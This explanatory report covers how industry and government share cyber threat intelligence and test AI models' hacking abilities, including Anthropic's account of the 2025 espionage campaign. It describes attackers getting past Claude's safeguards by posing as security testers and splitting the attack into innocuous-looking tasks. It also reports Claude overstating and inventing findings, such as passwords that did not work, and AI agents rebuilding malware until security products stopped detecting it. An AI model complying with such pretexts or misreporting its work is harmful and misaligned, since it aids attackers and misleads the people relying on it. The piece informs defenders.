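# How industry and government share cyber threat intelligence and test the hacking abilities of AI models

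## Background: threat data, AI models that can hack, and the bodies involved

Cyber threat intelligence is information about attackers and their tools, methods and targets that helps others detect or stop them. Companies, security firms and government agencies share it by email, on conference calls, through members' web portals and in automated feeds. AI developers have joined this exchange because attackers who use their models leave traces that the developers are best placed to see, and because the models have become good enough at breaking into software that governments want to examine them. In pre-release testing, an outside body evaluates a model before the developer makes it generally available. The results are also sensitive, and are now shared alongside the older kinds of data.

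### What the parties exchange

The most common type of threat data is the indicator of compromise, a technical trace of an attack that others can search for. Examples include the internet address of a server that attackers use to control infected machines, and the hash of a malicious file, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The victim or its security firm usually has the indicator first. Other organizations that the same attackers may target need it too, and can load it into a firewall within minutes.

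*Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (Iklody, Wagener and colleagues, 2018) explains that indicators go stale because attackers move to other machines or change their approach once owners clean up the compromised ones. *Learning When to Say Goodbye* (Tostes, Ventura and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect at a company with more than 300,000 employees. Of about 14 million indicators, only 5,789 ever matched anything in the company's records, or roughly one in 2,400. Of those that matched, 43% first did so on the day they were created, while others took more than a year.

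So when should a defender stop looking? Watching for an indicator costs money and analysts' attention, and dropping it risks missing an attack. Tostes and colleagues wrote the total cost as

$$C = c_{\text{mon}} N_{\text{mon}} + c_{\text{miss}} N_{\text{miss}}$$

where $N_{\text{mon}}$ is the number of days of watching, added up over all indicators, $N_{\text{miss}}$ is the number of missed matches, and each $c$ is the price of one. On this company's data, watching paid off only if a missed match cost at least 2,152 times as much as a day's watch on one indicator. At 10,000 times, the cheapest policy was to drop indicators after 248 days. Watching everything for ever made sense only above 10.5 million times. The data end in September 2020, and attackers who now change servers faster would presumably shorten these periods.

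Which indicators go stale soonest depends on how staleness is defined. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change. It ranks file hashes as the most fragile, since recompiling a program is enough to change its hash. Internet addresses and domain names take somewhat more work to change. Tostes and colleagues, however, found that hashes kept matching for longer than internet addresses. Both findings can be right, because an attacker can abandon a file in minutes, but the file remains malicious and old copies probably keep circulating, whereas an abandoned internet address may pass to an innocent new user.

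Accounts of attackers' methods keep their value longer. They describe how a group gets in, what it does next and which tools it prefers, and a group cannot change all that without rebuilding its way of working. Security firms and government agencies hold most of these accounts, because seeing a pattern takes many incidents and a lot of analysis. Paine and colleagues found that AlienVault, an open threat-intelligence community, listed 631 groups in January 2023, compared with about 5.5 million file hashes. The people who design defences need these accounts. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual review by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, advised defenders to watch for unusual behaviour because fixed indicators alone are no longer enough.

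A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code or a procedure that uses it. A flaw that has no fix yet is a "zero-day". Whoever finds a flaw has information that the software's maker needs first, followed by everyone who runs the software. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay. After publication, attackers can still use the flaw on any machine whose owner has not installed the fix.

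For VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity examined 495 flaws added to the security firm's list of known exploited vulnerabilities between January and June. Attackers had used 23% of them on or before the day of publication. The median gap between publication and known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Kutscher gives a mean of minus seven days for 2025, meaning that exploitation came an average of seven days before the fix. The two figures do not conflict, because Kutscher counts from the release of the fix and averages over the flaws that Mandiant tracked. Neither figure describes a typical flaw, since attackers never use most flaws.

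Incident reports come from the victim. Investigators, other firms in the same industry and agencies looking for a wider campaign all need them, but they often arrive late. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, and 122 days in espionage cases. Evidence can be lost in that time. Kutscher describes intrusions that lasted nearly 400 days at organisations that routinely delete their logs after 90 days. The technical details in a report therefore go out of date, as indicators do, but its explanation of what went wrong may stay useful for years.

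Results from tests of AI models belong to the developer and the testing body. Governments want these results so they can judge the risk of a release, and defenders want them so they can anticipate attacks. Testers usually confine the model to a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions from reaching anything outside. The target may be a cyber range, a simulated computer network where a model can attempt attacks without touching real systems. Results depend on whether the testers left the model's safeguards on. These safeguards include training that makes the model refuse harmful requests and filters that block them.

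Test results can become outdated within weeks. In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers wrote that their model Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. On 7 April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company's next model wrote 181 working exploits in a test where Opus 4.6 had written two. The March finding was still true of Opus 4.6, but after about a month it was no longer a good guide to what AI could do.

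### Why defenders share, and why they hold back

Sharing threat data can turn one organisation's detection into another's prevention, an idea that NIST, the US standards agency, takes from the security specialist Tony Sager in its guide to the subject. NIST gives the example of attackers who send malicious emails to several companies in one industry. One company posts a sample of the malicious software to a shared forum. Another, with better analysts, takes the sample apart, identifies the servers behind it and shares that information so that every member can block them.

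Useful threat intelligence may require very little data. When the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and industry investigated APT33, a hacking group that security firms regard as state-sponsored, they circulated 21 indicators in all: nine file hashes and email subject lines, five internet addresses and seven domain names. Paine and colleagues point out that sharing a single indicator may protect thousands of organisations, including small suppliers with no security team.

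These benefits go mostly to others. A company that fixes a weakness or exposes an attacker's server also protects firms that contributed nothing, and NIST observes that many organisations only consume indicators and never publish any. The contributor, meanwhile, takes on legal and reputational risks. Security logs can contain personal or confidential data, and disclosing it can lead to legal action. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing law) addresses part of this worry by protecting firms that share threat data, but reputation is harder to protect by law. Firms can contribute anonymously, but recipients trust unidentified sources less and cannot tell whether two anonymous warnings come from separate witnesses or the same one.

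Competition also discourages sharing. Some security firms sell their indicators as feeds, so they have little reason to give them to rivals for free.

Sharing can also help attackers. NIST warns that logs and scan results may reveal what a defender can detect, and attackers then change their timing, target or method. A leak can also spoil a police investigation. Published AI research could help attackers too, so the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has experts review all material from its *AI-Cyber Workstream* before publication. Classification further limits what governments can share, because much of what they know is secret, clearances are expensive, and many companies employ foreign nationals who cannot get one.

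### The Traffic Light Protocol

Senders who worry about where a warning will end up can mark it with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels that show how far recipients may share a message. A British agency, the National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre, devised it in 1999, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, took over its standardisation in 2015 and released version 2.0 in August 2022.

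The table follows the *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The right-hand column shows what each label means inside an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), through which firms in one sector exchange threat data.

| Label | Whom a recipient may tell | Inside an ISAC |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody else | No onward sharing |
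| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Their own organisation only | Even the ISAC's managers need the sender's permission to tell members |
| TLP:AMBER | Their own organisation and its clients, where they need to know | Managers may tell members if the sender sent it to the ISAC; ordinary members may not |
| TLP:GREEN | Their wider community, but not through public channels | Members may tell one another |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | No limit |

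FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* requires anyone who wants to share information more widely than its label allows to get explicit permission from the source. CISA lets a government analyst use AMBER+STRICT information to protect outside organisations, as long as the analyst does not show them the document. The labels have no legal force and do not override freedom-of-information laws or the 2015 sharing law. They work because a member who ignores them can expect to receive less information in future.

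### AI models that can hack

A cyber-capable AI model is one that can find vulnerabilities, write exploits or carry out stages of an attack with little human help. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, made the term familiar. Carlini and colleagues gave it a program and its source code, in a container with no internet connection, and asked it in a short paragraph to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check its guesses, and wrote up what it found. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training gave it a similar task overnight and had a working exploit in the morning.

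Attack and defence draw on the same skill because both begin with finding a flaw and showing that it is real, most convincingly with an input that triggers it. A defender then writes a fix, while an attacker develops that input into a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to do any of this. The ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided, which made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. If that holds for other models, a developer cannot easily build a model that excels at programming but lacks the ability to hack.

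Experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more eventually, and they cite the example of fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with random input until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and to a degree they did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of securing open-source software. Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly. The analogy is also imperfect because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and when they wrote, more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched.

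One response is trusted access: the developer releases a cyber-capable model, or a version with fewer restrictions, only to vetted users.

### The bodies involved

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the models, see how customers use them and decide who gets access. Security firms investigate break-ins and sell protection, which gives them much of the world's threat intelligence. Mandiant, for example, based its review of 2025 on more than 500,000 hours of investigations. The ISACs connect firms within a sector.

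In the United States, CISA is the civilian agency that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence service whose defensive directorate publishes warnings. In September 2026, for example, the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA accused China-based companies of copying American AI models on an industrial scale. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director also sets the classified threshold of cyber ability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

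Britain divides the work differently. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, helps British organisations defend themselves.

### What changed in 2026

Kutscher did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

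On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software.

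Governments reacted within weeks. On 10 June CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly, some within three days, and let lower-risk ones wait. The legal blog Inside Privacy reported that CISA linked the order to AI's effect on the number of flaws being found and the shrinking time to fix them.

Twelve days later, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) issued a joint warning. Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose cyber agencies coordinate on sharing threat intelligence, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The heads of six agencies signed the warning, including those of CISA and the NCSC and the NSA's cyber security director. They expected frontier AI models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They advised company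 leaders to expose fewer systems, patch faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten access and rehearse for a breach, and admitted that this advice was conventional. They also urged defenders to use AI.

The statement gives no evidence for its forecast, so readers had to rely largely on the signatories' authority. CyberScoop noted that the agencies cited no secret sources. It also read them as predicting that advanced hacking abilities would reach the public within the year, but the agencies wrote nothing that specific.

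Figures for the first half of 2026 support part of the warning. VulnCheck found that the number of newly published vulnerabilities rose 45% from the previous six months, while the number known to be exploited rose only 10%. Attackers had exploited 1.3% of the 1,061 flaws it could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, about the same share as for flaws in general. Garrity judged the effect of AI so far "real but modest", and added that exploitation is often discovered months or years after a flaw is published. The measurable strain up to June therefore fell mainly on the people who sort and repair flaws.

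## How AI developers find misuse and share it with one another

Counts of exploited flaws, such as VulnCheck's, rarely show whether the attacker used an AI model. The model's developer can often tell, because every request to a model it hosts passes through its servers. The developer has no record of the requests if attackers download the model and run it on their own machines.

### From a flag to a public report

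An investigation can start with an automated flag. Developers run classifiers, programs that sort requests by type, and look for accounts whose behaviour resembles known abuse. A single request seldom shows whether a user is malicious, because an attacker and a hired security tester may both ask a model to list the services on a network. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who posed as security testers and went unnoticed for a while, until their sustained activity triggered detection.

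Tips from outsiders can also start a case. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation built around a radio station in the Central African Republic. According to Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), investigators traced the work to a Russian-speaking user in Bangui and removed the account. They then built automated detection based on the user's behavior, so that software might catch similar operations without a tip.

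Human investigators work out which accounts belong together, who controls them and what they have done. They can uncover activity quite different from what first raised suspicion. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed expert community in Israel, whose website carried copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that presented Russia favorably.

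The developer bans accounts, sometimes before the investigation ends. Bans work badly when the attacker is using somebody else's account. In spring 2026 a lone French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software call a model. The hacktivist mixed their own requests with those of the keys' real owners. Shutting off such a key would also cut off a paying customer whose only mistake was leaving it exposed.

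A developer that finds misuse may tell victims, authorities and industry partners. Anthropic generally shares intelligence "where appropriate", so the company decides who receives it. When it acted against suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, it worked with victims, governments and industry partners to deal with the damage.

Developers publish public reports last, if they publish them at all. Anthropic's September report covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, so its oldest cases were about nine months old when it came out. Defenders could learn a good deal from it about attackers' methods, but they would need a faster channel to block a server that attackers were still using.

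### What a developer can and cannot see

A security firm usually arrives after a break-in and reconstructs events from logs and malicious files. An AI developer can read the instructions an attacker gave its model, so it sometimes knows what the attacker wanted. One Russian-speaking criminal used similar techniques against roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Anthropic learned that the attacker was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never succeeded. An investigator at any one of those companies would have found an attempt to steal credentials, but probably not the reason for it.

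An AI developer may see an operation earlier than anyone else. Social media companies usually notice a propaganda campaign once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic may see the operators choosing targets and drafting material. Anthropic can't see what happens after the campaign goes live, so its investigators use public reporting, open-source research and data from other platforms to find out.

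When someone uses a model for hacking, its developer can see the commands the model wrote and any results it received, but not the victim's own logs. The developer also cannot accept the model's account of events without checking it. In the 2025 espionage case, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Both the attackers and Anthropic's investigators had to check its claims.

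Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes Russian operators who mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for an unknown superior. These reports gave OpenAI the operation's internal account of itself, which outside researchers rarely get. But staff who report to a boss have a strong incentive to inflate their results, and OpenAI could not have confirmed those results from the prompts alone.

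Attackers also spread their work across several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model, and that threat activity seldom stays on one platform. Evidence of different stages of an attack may therefore be split among rival developers.

A case from the September report shows how companies' findings can complement each other. Anthropic followed a Russian-speaking espionage group whose activity it considers consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a state-linked hacking group. The group broke into at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi and used that access to send malware to guests' devices. Microsoft had already described this method in July 2026. Anthropic added that, on the attackers' side, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the malware and rebuilt it until they no longer did.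 This finding is more useful to defenders than another list of file hashes, because the group could replace the files automatically.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group had built a software framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A human operator entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests.

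The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. Some press accounts blurred the difference between targets and breaches. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported that the group breached at least 30 organisations. SC Media took a handful to mean three to five, a success rate of about 10 to 17%, and noted that such a low rate could mean either that defences worked or that the method had serious limits.

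Anthropic's investigators estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. They inferred this from patterns of activity and from the speed and volume of requests, which reached several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data to take.

In the first of the report's two examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the human work took five to twenty minutes. Humans therefore contributed roughly 3 to 5% of the time in these examples. Anthropic estimates that they contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort across the whole campaign, so its estimate must either measure something other than hours or include stages that needed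 more supervision. Anthropic did not publish the calculation.

The percentage also seems to exclude the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and took a lot of human labour. He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. The tools that Claude operated were mostly ordinary open-source programs for security testing. On this evidence, the attackers gained the ability to run many intrusions at once with few people, without needing new hacking techniques.

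Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. It notified affected organisations "as appropriate", along with authorities and industry partners, but named none of them. It also improved its classifiers and began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Klein based the attribution to China on overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state hackers, targets that suited the country's Ministry of State Security, and the operators' working hours. They mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are easy to fake, and Klein said he could not disclose all the evidence. When SC Media reviewed the case, no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution.

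### The complaint about missing indicators

Anthropic published its report in November without any indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote. *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, an article in The Stack, quotes a consultant who rated the report 90% "flex" and 10% value.

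Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has sharing agreements, but had not wanted to give them to the general public. A hospital or small manufacturer without such an agreement would have had to rely on its security supplier having one.

Publishing the indicators probably would not have helped defenders block much, because two months had passed since detection and many of them had probably gone stale. But organisations can still search their past logs for old indicators, and independent researchers can compare them with what they know of Chinese groups. Without any indicators, outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for the attribution.

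Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack but wanted different details: which tasks AI had actually sped up, how often people had to step in and where the model had failed, with examples of prompts and code. This seems the stronger criticism, because knowing how an AI-run attack fails would help defenders long after the attackers had changed servers. The same details would also help future attackers fix their frameworks, which is a reason to share some of them privately.

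Anthropic's September 2026 report partly addresses both complaints. It includes indicators for several hacking cases, including internet addresses, domains and Telegram group identifiers, and names some of the malware. It also explains in much more detail how attackers divided the work between people and AI agents.

### What the reports of 2026 contain

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all published threat reports in autumn 2026. The differences between them largely follow from what each company can observe.

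| Company | Report of autumn 2026 | Scope | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September | Selected cases in seven areas of harm, from hacking to weapons development | Use of Claude, supplemented by tips and public research |
| OpenAI | 8 October | Two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian | Use of ChatGPT |
| Google | 16 November | Misuse of Gemini and of other companies' AI tools | Use of Gemini, plus Google's own threat research |
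| Microsoft | 1 October | The whole threat landscape, July 2025 to June 2026 | Signals from Microsoft's products and services |

OpenAI devotes much of its reporting to deception. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) collects cases of romance and other scams, covert influence operations and one instance of "virtual targeting". The company has since also published reports on single campaigns. Its August report has separate sections on the actor, its use of AI, its other activity and the impact, so readers can see how much of the operation depended on a model. In October OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 for impact, the first it had disrupted at that level, and said it had passed information on both cases to the relevant authorities.

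Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far content spreads beyond where it started. It placed the Central African radio operation in Category Four. For hacking, it tries to judge "uplift", the difference AI made to an attack's speed, scale and depth. Uplift is harder to judge because it requires an estimate of what the same attackers would have managed without AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) takes a more standard approach, classifying Anthropic's cases by MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Some of its results went into Verizon's annual review of data breaches, where defenders who don't read AI companies' blogs might see them.

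Google has the widest view of the four in one respect, since it can draw on both a major AI model and Mandiant's investigations. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combined the two and described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that the company's discovery of the exploit may have prevented this.

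SecurityBrief US describes a September case in which an intruder entered a victim's cloud account through an exposed access token, switched on the victim's AI services and tried to obtain more graphics hardware. Google disabled accounts and other assets tied to several such campaigns. The November edition of the series from Google Threat Intelligence Group is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, highlights a framework that exploited flaws without human input. Fixes for those flaws already existed, so the finding matters most to organisations that are slow to install them.

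Google offered indicators to registered users with its February report, according to iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state-backed hackers in late 2025*. This was a middle course between publishing them openly and sharing them under a private agreement. Registering is easier than entering such an agreement, but attackers may be able to register too.

Microsoft's annual report, which Cox (2026) introduced on 1 October in *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report*, covers AI alongside ransomware, state-backed hacking and supply-chain security. Microsoft (2026) counts more than 165 trillion security signals and about 5.2 billion screened emails a day, and compares its figures with those of the previous year, so it can show trends in attacks as a whole. Anthropic, by contrast, warns that its cases are the most notable and novel ones and do not represent typical misuse.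 They therefore cannot show how common AI-assisted hacking is or whether it is growing.

Some of the autumn reports concern attacks on the developers themselves. In adversarial distillation, one company trains its model on the outputs of another company's without permission. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes operators who manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing their hidden reasoning. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports Anthropic's accusations against seven Chinese labs. Operators affiliated with Alibaba ran the largest campaign, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Developers have a commercial interest in such cases, so they can easily justify sharing information about them, although doing so is awkward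 between competitors.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

An attacker banned by one developer can open an account with another. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement that lets them warn each other. The members, none of them Chinese, are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out three categories of information that the agreement covers:

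- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws in frontier models. Examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and data poisoning, the planting of harmful material in training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. Members may share details of suspected attackers, routes of attack and technical indicators.
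- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale. These include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and a model's capacity to act on its own.

These definitions focus more on the models than on the people attackers use them against. The 2025 espionage campaign seems to qualify, since the operators manipulated Claude with a false story. But a fraudster who asks a model for a polite business letter has not manipulated it, so the letter may fall outside the agreement even if it later deceives thousands of people. The Forum argues that the narrow scope gives members information their specialists can use and makes them more likely to keep taking part.

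The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief of 12 May, lists nine permitted uses of shared information, including threat detection, testing, safety research and better safeguards. For example, a member that receives a jailbreak from a rival may generate training examples to fix the same weakness in its own model. It may not use the material for purposes unrelated to safety and security. Without such a rule, a company that shared details of a model's weaknesses or abilities could be giving a competitor free research.

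Competition law is a further difficulty, because rivals who meet to discuss their products can end up coordinating them. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust rules, but its public documents describe them only in outline. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that companies still needed clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows them to share, and that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). A company will tend to leave out anything it is unsure it can share, which may include the names of suspected customers or competitors.

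He also asked policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. He said the Forum complements the ISACs, and that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including CAISI. The companies' agreement with one another does not by itself give a hospital or a power company access to their warnings, so someone still has to pass them on.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that, after almost a year of sharing, members had exchanged material in the agreed categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which can serve legitimate or harmful ends. It planned next to try sharing with AI companies outside the Forum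 and to build more channels to governments where needed.

In May the Forum called the first year's results promising and credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document gives a count, a date or an example of an attack that a warning stopped. Outsiders cannot tell whether all six companies contribute or some only receive, or how many days pass between a discovery and a warning. In the espionage case, Klein said that Anthropic had shared indicators with companies under agreements, but did not say whether any went through the Forum. Publishing the number of items shared and the typical delay would resolve much of the doubt, and the Forum could do so without revealing any jailbreaks.

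### Sharing, reporting and responding

The May brief also argues that companies and governments confuse three activities. The table follows its definitions.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all parties | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
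| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |
| Who takes part | Companies, researchers and governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Anthropic's handling of the espionage campaign included both incident response, when it banned the accounts and warned the victims, and information sharing, when it sent indicators to other technology firms. Its notice to the authorities is harder to classify, because the Forum ties reporting mainly to legal duties but accepts that companies may also report voluntarily. The Forum itself takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to its slides for a May 2026 NIST workshop.

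The distinction matters most to the Frontier Model Forum where a law might treat the activities as one. If telling a competitor about a suspicious account also created a duty to tell a regulator, companies would share less. The Forum therefore wants mandatory reports only for clearly defined incidents, and voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings. It also points out that an authority required to receive reports may not have the staff to act on them.

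The argument is reasonable, but it comes from a body whose members would have to file the reports. If reporting is purely voluntary, a company that has a near miss decides whether anyone else hears about it. A regulator would then struggle to tell whether a company that filed no reports had no near misses or chose not to disclose them.

The Forum has a stronger case on deadlines. It warns that requiring a full explanation too early will produce unreliable reports. Anthropic needed ten days to map the 2025 campaign, and a report due on the second day could have contained little more than some suspect accounts and a few likely targets. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would address most of that objection and still let the authorities start warning victims.

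## How threat data reaches government, and the law that protects those who report

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum can warn one another about an attacker, but a water utility that the attacker is about to hit is not a member. In the United States, the utility would normally get the warning through the water sector's ISAC or through CISA, the civilian cyber agency. Developers can choose whether to report anything to CISA, and their choice depends largely on what the agency does with reports and whether sending one could expose them to legal action.

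### A report to CISA, step by step

CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, describes how threat data reaches government. CISA wrote it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its forum for working with companies and foreign agencies. The playbook is intended for AI providers, developers and the organisations that adopt their products.

Suppose a developer finds that a customer has used its model to write exploits for a controller common in waterworks. The playbook's checklist for reporting this covers what happened, when and how the developer noticed, and which AI systems were involved. It also covers technical details, such as server addresses and the attacker's methods, as well as the effect on others and the steps the developer has already taken. The developer adds a Traffic Light Protocol label to show how widely CISA may share the report.

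CISA's analysts then triage the report, judging whether it is credible, how serious it is and who is in danger. Next they enrich it by comparing it with information they already have from victims, security firms and other agencies. An internet address that meant little to the developer may match one that a utility reported the week before. This comparison is the most valuable thing the government adds, because the developer usually cannot see the victim's network.

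Depending on the case, CISA may notify the threatened water utilities privately, start coordinated disclosure with the controller's maker, or publish an advisory. Recipients can include other federal agencies, companies in the JCDC, the ISACs and foreign partners. A developer that cautiously marks its report TLP:RED can defeat the purpose of sending it, because CISA then needs the developer's permission to tell the utilities.

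The playbook commits CISA to no timetable, so a server address may be useless by the time an analyst has enriched it.

CISA has since moved the playbook's press release to its web archive, with a notice that archived pages may not reflect current policy or programmes. Agencies routinely archive old pages, so this does not prove that CISA has dropped the process, but a developer deciding whom to call would still want to know whether anyone is staffing it.

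### An agency with fewer people and a rival task force

CISA has lost about a third of its workforce during President Trump's second term, according to The Record's *DHS chief signals efforts to reshape CISA*. The president's budget for fiscal 2027 would cut more than $700 million from the agency, which had a budget of $3 billion before earlier cuts. Republicans had complained for years that CISA's work against election disinformation singled out conservatives. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin has promised to revitalise the agency. In November 2026, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead it.

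Cybersecurity Dive reports that more than a thousand people have left CISA, including many of its experts on AI security. The agency can run automated feeds of indicators with few staff, but it needs more people for triage and enrichment, and a report about AI misuse needs an analyst who understands both the model and the network under attack. Former officials and industry leaders told Axios they feared CISA could no longer prepare utilities and banks for AI-driven attacks (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026).

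Meanwhile, the June 2026 executive order on AI security gave CISA the added task of helping state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Nick Andersen, who became CISA's acting director at the end of February, insisted that the agency was ready to play a leading role.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists the other named members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of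 the named members comes from CISA.

Yet the task force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and operators of critical infrastructure, which overlaps heavily with CISA's existing work. Geller (2026) pointed out CISA's omission the next day in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. A month later CISA was still missing from public discussion of the group, and experts told Geller for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA's staff may be helping behind the scenes. But a power company with a warning about an AI-run attack could now plausibly send it to either the task force or CISA, and only CISA has published instructions for doing so.

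### The AI-ISAC and the forum that replaced CIPAC

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House proposed a centre called the AI-ISAC to share information about threats to and from AI across all the critical infrastructure sectors. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, would lead it together with the office of the national cyber director and CAISI, the government's model-testing centre.

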